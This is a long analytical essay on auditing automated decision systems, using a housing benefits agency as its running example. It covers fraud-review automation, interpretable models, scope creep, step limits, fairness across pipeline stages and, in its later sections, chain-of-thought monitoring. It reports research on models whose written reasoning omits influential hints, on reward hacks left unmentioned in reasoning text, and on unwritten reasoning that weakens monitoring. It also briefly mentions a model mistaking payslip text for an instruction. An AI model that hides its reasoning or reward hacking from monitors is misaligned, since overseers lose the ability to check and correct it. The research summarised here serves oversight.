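| Transactions | Limit on fraud among approvals | Automated | Reviewed by people | Actual fraud among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| Card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Bitcoin transfers | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automated transactions. Only the Bitcoin data ever supported automatic blocking.

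More auditing can reduce the analysts' work or add to it. With a three-day delay, they reviewed 27.0% of online payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, there was too little evidence to automate as much, and at 30%, the audits took up much of the time that automation saved.

The results depend heavily on how fast the company assumes the risk may rise. If it assumes 2.5% of the limit per period, automation falls to 5.4% for online payments, 5.4% for card payments and 59.5% for Bitcoin. At 10% per period, automation stops in all three datasets. Deng had specified in advance that it should also stop at that rate in a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications, but the software still handled 99.2% of cases. The evidence was only one period old, so the allowance used up just a tenth of the limit. A company therefore can't rely on one assumed rate to turn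 automation off everywhere.

Deng simulated the audits and the delays, and no analysts took part. The simulated audits were always correct, whereas human reviewers miss some errors. If auditors had recognised only four in five of the fraudulent payments, the 85 errors in the decision record would imply about 106 actual errors. The upper bound would then be about 2.3%, and the threshold would have failed.

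The housing agency could use the same procedure to approve some claims automatically while caseworkers handle every refusal. A small agency that audits one claim in ten, or eight per working day, would need about ten weeks to complete 390 audits, even if all of them concerned claims it hopes to automate and none revealed an error.

### Readable models for narrow tasks

A model simple enough for people to read in full may be able to handle a task if the task is narrow enough. Rudin argues that organisations should use such interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An explanation that matches the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. If it matched every time, the organisation could discard the model and use the explanation.

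One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, the risk tool from the *Loomis* case, which uses more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

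An algorithm found the rules by minimising the error rate on past cases plus a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list of rules can take a very long time in principle, but the algorithm found this one in under a minute.

Interpretable models often require more work from experts, and companies may struggle to make money from a model made of three rules that anybody can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

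The proposal depends on how much accuracy a readable model loses. Rudin says the loss is often negligible for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more from understanding the data and correcting mistakes in it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a similar experience at the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, where Bruce Hoadley found that all models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well. A possible reason, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), is that noisy data tend to allow many models that are about equally accurate, and when there are many, some are usually simple.

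Other comparisons do find a loss of accuracy. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that combinations of many models were more accurate than decision trees and lists of rules on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, though the difference was limited. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best on it, so an agency would have to try several.

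Newer opaque models have increased the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared interpretable and opaque methods on four collections of datasets. One of the interpretable methods, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), adds up a separate contribution from each input. CatBoost, a strong opaque method of a kind already common when Rudin wrote, was on average at most two percentage points more accurate than the EBM, and slightly less accurate on one collection. But TabICLv2, an opaque model trained in advance to make predictions on new tables, was 1.4 to 5.1 points more accurate than the EBM.

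A leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It rates 99 methods on 51 datasets using Elo, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. The best opaque model scores 1,957 and the best EBM 1,254, so the opaque model should win on about 98% of datasets, though Elo doesn't measure how large those wins are. Rudin's claim was roughly right about the opaque methods of 2018, but the evidence no longer supports it as a general rule.

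Eisenberg and colleagues propose a compromise in which an opaque model finds similar past cases and a simple formula, fitted partly to those cases, makes the prediction. The method is only 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2. But each case gets its own formula, and the formula does not show why the opaque model chose those cases. An auditor could check the arithmetic behind one refusal but could not read the whole system the way they could read three rules.

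If the EBM's gap of 1.4 to 5.1 points applied to the housing agency's 20,000 claims, a readable model would make 280 to 1,020 more mistakes a year than an opaque one. Easier auditing might not justify that increase. But most of the agency's work involves no prediction. The law sets the income formula and the eligibility rules, so writing them as readable code doesn't reduce accuracy. Only the part that reads documents is likely to need an opaque model.

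### Authorising a use

Konrad and colleagues argue that an organisation can justify using an opaque model if it authorises one specific use and checks that use properly. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating an understanding of a model's internal workings as the decisive condition for using it. That understanding is useful evidence, but it does not show whether anyone is monitoring the system or whether someone refused a tenancy can appeal.

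They tie permission to a specific use because a model that is good at one task may be bad at a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, AI made consultants faster and better at many tasks. But on one complex managerial task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Newer models may well succeed at that task and fail at others. At the housing agency, proof that a model reads payslips correctly would likewise be weak evidence that it reads tenancy agreements well.

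They compare this kind of permission with a surgeon's licence. A surgeon has to pass exams and work within a defined role, and can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence, but nobody demands a theory of how the surgeon thinks. The comparison supports the claim that organisations can responsibly use opaque expertise, but software may need a narrower licence than a surgeon. A surgeon who performs one operation well will probably perform similar ones well, but this is less certain for a model. A surgeon also treats only a few patients a day, so colleagues may notice a decline before it harms many people, whereas software that decides 10,000 claims a day can do much more damage in the same time.

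To record whether a use has the necessary safeguards, Konrad and colleagues propose a profile called Verification Coverage. It has six parts, for which the housing agency might supply this evidence:

| Part | What it asks | Evidence at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved scope? | The log shows that 97% of slips came from approved payroll providers |
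| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A caseworker can compare the pay period with the slip |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice a decline? | Staff check a random sample every month |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | The file names the head of benefits |
| Contestability | Can people get reasons and appeal? | Letters state the income figure and how to dispute it |
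| Revocation readiness | What would lead the agency to restrict or stop the system? | The head of benefits must turn it off after five misread slips in a sample of 500 |

Each part scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. An agency with everything except a plan for withdrawing the system would score 0, although its average would be 0.83. A 0 on any required part blocks authorisation. If every part scores 1, the authorities can consider the system, but they may still object to its purpose or its remaining risks.

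Konrad and colleagues also grade the rules in five sectors as high, medium or low on each part. Medicine does well on most parts, but only 62 of 692 documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of performance after release. Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but the public usually can't tell whether a lending model is getting worse. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but has no clear rule for when to withdraw one. Operators of self-driving vehicles report crashes, but pedestrians have few ways to challenge the systems. Criminal justice gets the lowest grade on four of the six parts.

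Every sector gets the lowest grade at least once, so if that grade counted as 0, the weakest-part rule would withhold authorisation in all five. Konrad and colleagues say that the lack of follow-up studies would block authorisation of medical devices, so they may accept this result. Governments are unlikely to stop so many systems at once, and might instead use the profile to decide which safeguard to improve first.

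Some decisions, such as whether someone deserves a second chance, have no reliable check. For these, Konrad and colleagues would forbid the software to act alone but allow it to support a named person who is responsible for the decision. That person would face all the difficulties of human review.

### Many bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to AI far more capable than people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes such AI as a large collection of services, including services that develop new services, rather than as the single agent pursuing its own goals that many writers had imagined. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler said that services do something a person supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". For example, a translation service finishes when it has translated the text.

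Drexler distinguishes limits on a system's task from limits on its knowledge. A translator needs broad knowledge of the world to choose the right words, but its task can still be narrow. Organisations can also restrict what an opaque system can do by controlling the information and resources it receives. The housing agency could therefore use a model with knowledge of medicine and law, as long as it gives the model only a payslip and accepts only a pay period as output.

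AI has developed somewhat differently from what Drexler expected. Developers adapt one general language model to many services instead of building a specialised system for each. This makes the distinction between task and knowledge more important, because a general model could do many things besides the task it has been given. Drexler accepts that services would mitigate the problem of controlling a general agent without solving it, and that they could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

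### When scope widens after approval

Suppose the agency gets approval for software that reads payslips for new claims. A few months later, staff use it for self-employed tenants because the queue is long. Then they use it to look for undeclared income, add last year's tax data, and let it demand repayments. Each change seems small, but there are now two kinds of tenant, two questions, two sources of data and two actions. These can be combined in 16 ways, and the audit covered one of them.

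This gradual widening, often called scope creep, is hard to detect from error rates. If staff add 200 difficult claims to 20,000 easy ones and the software gets 10% of the new claims wrong, the overall error rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. The share of claims outside the approved scope, which Verification Coverage records under domain coverage, rises from zero to 1% and is easier to notice. The agency can also make the software reject any claim outside its approved scope until somebody approves an extension. Deng's procedure similarly leaves a new range of scores with analysts until audits support automating it.

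Such controls cannot prevent people from changing how they use the output. If managers start treating an unclear pay period as a sign of fraud, the payslip program's inputs, question and actions stay the same. An auditor who examines only the program would miss the change, so someone also has to record which decisions use its results.

### When only instructions limit a general model

An agency could instruct a general language model to read the pay period on a payslip and do nothing else. But if the model can still open the tenant's whole file, search the internet and send letters, the auditor has to find out whether it follows the instruction in every situation. Narrowing the scope was supposed to avoid having to test endless cases like this. The model might, for example, mistake text in a payslip for a new instruction.

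The agency can instead enforce the limit outside the model. Ordinary software could send the model one image with the tenant's name covered, give it no other tools, and accept only "four weeks", "one month" or "unclear" as an answer. No other answer can get through, whatever happens inside the model. An auditor can check the surrounding software and then measure how often each answer is wrong. The instruction still helps the model do the task, but the auditor no longer has to rely on it as a safeguard.

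This approach works better for payslips than for open-ended work. If the model writes a letter explaining a refusal, the agency cannot list the acceptable answers in advance. The agency can stop the model from sending the letter, but a person still has to read it.

### When the narrow task is harmful

Rudin's three-rule model is about as narrow and readable as a model can be, but people can still object to using it. It predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. It counts being young and male against people. Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets the research used, so the rules may affect racial groups differently without mentioning race. The Dutch student finance rule affected students with a migration background in a similar way. Even an accurate prediction of arrest does not establish that a court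 should keep someone in jail because of it.

Narrow scope makes that argument easier to have, because critics can quote the exact rule they object to and calculate whom it affects. They still have to decide whether the rule is acceptable. For example, a housing agency's program could refuse every claim with a missing signature. It might follow the regulations and pass every accuracy audit, but still leave people homeless when a caseworker could have sent the form back to be signed.

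## What does limiting the number of reasoning steps achieve?

A system with a narrow task may still take many steps to finish it, and any of them can go wrong. If each step is right with probability p, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a system can take before its chance of complete success falls below s as ln s / ln p, where p is its chance of getting each step right. For a 90% chance of complete success, a system that is 99% accurate per step can take about 10 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can take about 105. No single step limit can therefore suit every system, and an agency should revise its limit when it changes models.

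The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that one error spoils the result because the system never corrects itself. Suppose instead that 10% of the housing agency's claims are hard, with a 10% chance of error at each step, and that the software makes no errors on the rest. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of claims now get through 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% before. The agency would then do better to send the hard claims to caseworkers than to add checkpoints to every claim. Some errors also don't change the result. If the software reads a monthly wage of 900 euros as 910, the tenant is still below the limit of 1,250.

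### How often to check

Checkpoints after every ten steps divide a 100-step task into ten stretches, each with a 9.6% chance of containing an error. If the checks catch and correct 90% of faulty stretches, about 1% of stretches stay faulty, and all ten are right 91% of the time. A single check at the end with the same 90% catch rate does slightly better, at 94%. The whole run is faulty 63% of the time, and the check misses one faulty run in ten, which leaves 6%. The final check does better because it needs to succeed only once, however many faults the run contains, while a run with three faulty stretches needs three successful checks.

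With these assumptions, frequent checkpoints give better results only if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in a long stretch of steps than in a short one. The final check does worse than frequent checkpoints once its catch rate drops below about 86%. With a catch rate of 50%, the run would succeed only 68% of the time.

The 94% also depends on the assumption that whoever finds a fault corrects it perfectly. If the same software simply redoes the rejected work, and may get it wrong again, the order changes:

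| Checks, each catching 90% of faulty work | Success if corrections are perfect | Success if the software redoes rejected work | Average number of steps with redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 100 |
| One, after step 100 | 94% | 85% | 233 |
| After every ten steps | 91% | 90% | 109 |
| After every step | 90% | 90% | 101 |

If the reviewer checks the work only at the end, 57% of attempts are rejected, and the software starts again from the beginning each time. With ten checkpoints, it repeats only ten steps after a rejection. Checking after every step saves little more work and requires about 101 checks instead of 11, which matters a great deal if the reviewers are people.

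A reviewer with 100 steps to read may well lose concentration, so reviewers may miss more faults as the number of steps between checkpoints grows. But reviewing only a few steps at a time can also hide faults. If the software counts a bonus as regular pay in one step and as one-off income in another, each step looks sensible by itself, and only someone who sees the whole file will notice that the software counted the money twice. An agency with frequent checkpoints may still need a final review of the whole file.

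### Errors that breed errors

Experiments on language models give some support to early correction. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, whereas a constant accuracy of 99% would have given an 86% chance.

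The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. By turn 100, accuracy had dropped somewhat even when every earlier answer was right, and it dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Bigger models had the same problem. For such models, correcting mistakes early saves work and makes later errors less likely.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes. One of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These results weaken the case for early correction but do not remove it, because one wrong total makes the later totals wrong even if the model adds correctly from then on.

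Checking only a model's final answer can miss faulty reasoning. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training models on school math word problems: outcome supervision, which rewards a correct final answer, and process supervision, which rewards each correct step. The two led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, either directly or from a model trained to imitate that feedback. With their best methods, 3.4% of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

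In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained an automatic checker on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. When choosing among many attempts at each competition problem, the checker picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a checker trained only on final answers. Both studies suggest that an automatic checker finds more faults when it learns from steps. They provide weaker evidence about caseworkers, and mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of checking because a step is usually either valid or not.

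### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and checks every step. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that worked through the whole puzzle alone almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

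MAKER uses separate calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Every call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

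pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.999 and a required lead of two votes, the wrong move wins about one time in a million, so the chance of a perfect game is only 35%. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of a perfect game to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

MAKER also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. The model was wrong in roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

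The study also calculates what happens if each call makes several moves. Two votes then agree only if their whole sequences match, which becomes less likely as the sequences get longer. If p is the chance of getting each move right and m is the number of moves per call, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At 99% accuracy per move, making ten moves per call instead of one raises the cost by 9%, while 100 moves make it 2.7 times as high and 1,000 moves about 23,000 times. Longer sequences therefore make checking by vote harder, but at this accuracy the system would gain little from limiting calls to fewer than ten moves.

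The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Every move is the same kind of task, and the position of the disks provides all the information needed for the next call. Because the correct move is known at every step, the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full run. The errors were also mostly random. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times.

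A housing claim has few of these features. If a payslip is so faded that "4 weeks" looks like "1 month", every call may misread it the same way, and voting won't correct the mistake. Someone also has to work out the steps for an unusual claim. Meyerson and colleagues call this "insight", as distinct from the "execution" they tested, and report promising early results on multiplication problems that the system had to split up itself. They also acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle.

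At 45 seconds per move, one person would have needed more than seven working years to check this run by hand. MAKER is evidence against capping the total number of steps, since a million steps caused no trouble when each had a good automatic check. It supports limiting the number of steps between checks, at least where a good automatic check exists.

### Letting a program hold the state

MAKER still relies on the model to write down the new position after each move, and the next call starts from that position. An ordinary program could compute the position instead, which would remove one source of error.

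The housing agency could follow this principle throughout. A program keeps the record of the claim and determines the next step. When a step requires a judgement that can't be made by rule, the program sends the model one question with a fixed set of answers, such as the one about the pay period. It saves the question, the material it sent, the answer and the time. Then it calculates the income itself and moves on to the next question.

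An auditor can rerun any one of these calls without reprocessing the rest of the claim. Unless the program includes the model's earlier answers in a call, mistakes in those answers cannot make the model more error-prone. The auditor can also test the program without the model. If a claim involves five questions with three possible answers each, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences of answers, and the auditor can feed in all of them to see what the program does.

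A wrong answer in the record still undermines every later step, so the design still needs checkpoints, though it makes them easier to add. The program also gets stuck on claims its developers did not foresee. It could have the model propose extra steps and hold them as a draft until a caseworker approves them. The caseworker then has to judge whether the steps make sense, because the program can only test whether it can run them.

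The log of such a system records the program's queries and the model's outputs, but not how the model produced those outputs. The agency could also prompt the model to explain its outputs, but an auditor would still need to determine whether those explanations are reliable.

### When the written steps are not the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model may reach its answer in some other way, even though the chain of thought looks like a record of the steps it took.

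In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to test questions, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was A. Wrong hints lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, yet the written reasoning almost never mentioned them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. At the housing agency, a model might write that a slip covers four weeks because it lists 20 working days, even though the payroll company's logo determined the answer.

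A model can also work out its reasoning before writing it down. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites studies in which researchers could predict a model's reasoning steps from its internal state before it had written them. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes. If they insert a mistake and the model still gives the same answer, it was probably not relying on that part of the text.

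*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, nevertheless argues that a model's written reasoning is valuable for oversight. Its main argument is that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, must use the text as working memory for any long calculation in which each step needs the previous one. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a series of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Models also learn from human writing, so people can usually understand what the models write.

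Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from a tendency to do so. On easy tasks the model does not need the text, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the reasoning was harmless. Even on hard tasks, the model may leave some of its reasoning unwritten. They recommend that developers measure how well people or programs can monitor a model through its chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model.

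Splitting a system into simple questions makes its answers easier to check, but this argument implies that it also makes the explanations less trustworthy. For example, reading the pay period on a pay slip is easy enough that the model can probably do it without any written reasoning. An auditor should therefore compare the answer with the slip and give little weight to the model's account of how it read it.

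### Training on the text

Process supervision could make this problem worse. When developers reward a model for reasoning that looks right, it may learn to write better-looking text without changing how it reaches its answers. Lightman and colleagues avoided this risk by using their checker to choose among finished solutions rather than to train the model that wrote them. According to Korbak and colleagues, training for reasoning models mostly rewards the outcome and does not directly supervise the chain of thought, which is one reason the chain of thought can be informative.

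Google has published a small test of the risk. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes an experimental run where training also put pressure on the reasoning text. Reward hacks are cases where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of them that went unmentioned in the reasoning text rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google had not used the run for any released model, and one small run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

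Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output, without judging whether the text looks good. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning text had become less informative, and made the text more relevant to the final answer in models without that problem. What the reward measures seems to matter more than whether developers train on the reasoning text.

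### How much can happen between two words

A limit on written reasoning steps does not count any reasoning that a model leaves unwritten. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much unwritten reasoning a model could do. It breaks the model's computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and marks the points at which the model produces something people can read. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no readable point, where each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that run in parallel do not add to the depth.

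A network can add up four numbers, for example, by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the two results, so the depth is 2 although there are three additions. In a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output, the three stages have depths of 2, 4 and 3, or 9 in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on depth of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. Producing a single token may therefore take thousands of operations in sequence, though each is far simpler than what a person would call a step.

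The depth depends heavily on a model's design. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations to the depth. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model can keep an unreadable memory between tasks, the depth has no limit, because any amount of earlier computation may have gone into the memory.

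The measured depth also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a passage and revises it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people cannot understand the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a stricter rule. A point counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or trained the model to use the old ones to encode something else. Anyone who knows the design and training plan can apply this rule before training starts. But the measured depth stays the same if ordinary training later makes the text illegible, so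 a low depth does not guarantee that people can follow the reasoning.

Depth limits how much unwritten reasoning a model can do, but models may get better at using the same depth. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a December 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was about six minutes. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) had reported in September that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Yet Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

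OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written working when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some design changes. OpenAI expects the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. A limit on the number of written steps may therefore become looser with each new model, even if the number stays the same.

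### What a step limit must count

A step limit should count results that later work relies on and that nobody outside the model has checked. Counting lines of reasoning is a poor substitute, because a model can write ten lines for one inference or none for several. Counting calls to the model is better, but only if each call returns a result that someone can compare with evidence.

The limit has to cover both the number of unchecked results and the length of the longest chain among them. Suppose the software reads 20 weekly payslips separately and a program adds up the wages. The longest chain has only two steps, so an auditor can trace an error easily. But if each reading is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is just 82%.

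| What happens between two checks | What it looks like | What the agency should count |
|---|---|---|
| One model call reads the whole file and refuses the claim | Ten lines of reasoning | One unchecked result that hides an unknown number of inferences |
| The model reads the pay period, and a program calculates income and applies the limit | Three steps | One model result, plus two calculations that the agency can verify in advance |
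| The model reads 20 payslips, and a program adds them up | 21 steps | 20 model results in a chain of two steps |
| The model reads a slip with the help of unreadable notes from earlier claims | One step | No meaningful number, until the agency removes the notes or makes them readable |

By this count, version A of the housing system satisfies a limit of one step per checkpoint, although it is the harder version to audit. The agency therefore also has to require that each result answer a question narrow enough for a caseworker or a test to settle without redoing the whole claim. It can then use measured accuracy to set the number of steps allowed between checks. If the model reads pay periods correctly 99% of the time and the agency wants at least a 90% chance that everything since the last check is right, it can allow about ten readings between checks.

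## What new faults and costs come from splitting a system up?

A system can fail an audit even if each of its parts passes one. Suppose an employer hires people in three stages: a CV screen, a written test and an interview. At each stage, 50% of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 42.5% from group B, which is 85% of group A's rate. If 1,000 people apply from each group, 125 from group A get a job, but only about 77 from group B. Group B's overall success rate is about 61% of group A's (0.85³ ≈ 0.61).

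Guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the whole process fails this four-fifths test even though every stage passes it. With the same ratio at every stage, an overall ratio of 80% would require about 93% per stage in a three-stage process and about 96% in a five-stage one.

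The ratios multiply because each stage's pass rate counts only the applicants who reached that stage. If an auditor instead tests every stage on all 2,000 applicants, multiplying the ratios may not give the overall ratio. For example, if all three stages reject the same people, the second and third reject no one else, and the overall ratio stays at 85%. The auditor therefore can't work out the overall ratio from these separate tests and has to follow applicants through the whole process.

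The EEOC guidelines start with the whole process, and usually require an employer to examine the separate stages only if the total shows an adverse impact. But checking only the total can miss an unfair stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black employees of a state department sued over a promotion exam that had a disparate impact, and their employer replied that its promotions were racially balanced overall. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence. A balanced total doesn't help someone whom an unfair exam has excluded, so an auditor needs to check both the stages and the whole.

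The four-fifths threshold is only a rough indicator, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) warns against confusing it with the legal concept. The threshold may also disappear from federal guidance. The National Law Review reported that the commission expected to take final action in November 2026 on rescinding parts of the guidelines, but had not yet issued a final rule. The arithmetic applies to any fairness test that an auditor carries out stage by stage.

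### Fairness under composition

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that programs that each meet a standard called individual fairness can break it together when they compete for the same people. This standard, which they use for most of the paper, requires that two people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome.

In one of their examples, a web page has room for a single advertisement. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer's program bids to show each of them its ad 80% of the time. A household goods company always outbids the employer, and it bids for Anna 60% of the time and for Ben 10%, because Anna buys more of its products. Anna then sees the job ad only 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8), compared with 72% for Ben (0.9 × 0.8). The employer treated them identically, and the other company had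 a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

The website could fix this by choosing one of the two advertisers at random and running only that advertiser's program. If each advertiser has an even chance, Anna and Ben both see the job ad 40% of the time. But the page stays empty more often, which Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge as the main drawback.

A less careful correction can hide the problem. If the household goods company bids mainly for new mothers, the employer may notice that too few women see its ad and raise its bids for all women. The ad then reaches more women without children, so the overall figures for men and women look equal, but mothers still don't see it. The employer may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent, in which case an audit of its own program could not reveal this.

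*Fair Pipelines* (2017) examines decisions made in sequence, using the example of interviewing followed by hiring. It finds that, under certain assumptions, unfairness towards qualified applicants multiplies across the stages, so a 10% gap at each stage becomes a 21% gap overall. It also describes a case in which an employer corrects a bias at the first stage and the second stage cancels the correction.

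*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that a two-stage process can be arbitrarily unfair, even if each stage looks fair on its own, when the second stage compares people with whoever else passed the first. In the paper's example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two equally able people have the same chance of being hired, but the company always puts one of them on a team with a star. An audit of hiring would find equal chances, and an audit of promotions would find that the best performer always won, yet the person on the star's team has almost no chance of promotion. The paper concludes that whoever designs one stage must take the other into account, though it also gives methods that leave the later stage some flexibility.

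### Faults at the joins

Errors can also arise between two parts that both work correctly. Suppose a housing agency's income limit is 1,250 euros gross, and a claimant's payslip shows gross pay of 1,300 and net pay of 1,050. The extraction part returns 1,050 as "monthly pay", and the income part treats this as gross, so the agency approves a claim it should refuse. Testing each part separately would miss the error, because 1,050 does appear on the payslip and the income part gives correct results when testers enter gross figures.

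The number of joins depends on how the parts exchange data. Five parts in a row have four joins, but five parts that can all exchange data with each other have ten. If the agency runs 40 systems that all exchange data, it has 780 pairs to consider.

Information can also get lost when one part passes its results to the next. Suppose the extraction part reads 500 faded pay slips as covering four weeks, and 200 of those readings are wrong. If it passes on only the words "four weeks", the next part treats all 500 readings as certain. A single model with access to the whole file might catch an error by noticing an employer's letter that states the monthly salary. The agency could have the extraction part send its level of confidence too, but the agency would have to foresee everything that later parts might need.

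When two parts of a system respond to each other's output, a small mismatch can grow with every round. The two Amazon booksellers whose programs priced a biology book above 1.7 million dollars both seem to have had sensible strategies. One apparently owned a copy and wanted to undercut its competitor slightly. The other probably didn't, so it had to charge enough to buy the first seller's copy and still make a profit. But neither seller could tell from its own program that the two rules together would keep pushing prices up. If either seller had set a maximum price of 100 dollars, a book that started at 50 dollars would have stopped at about 100 after three rounds.

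### Teams of AI agents

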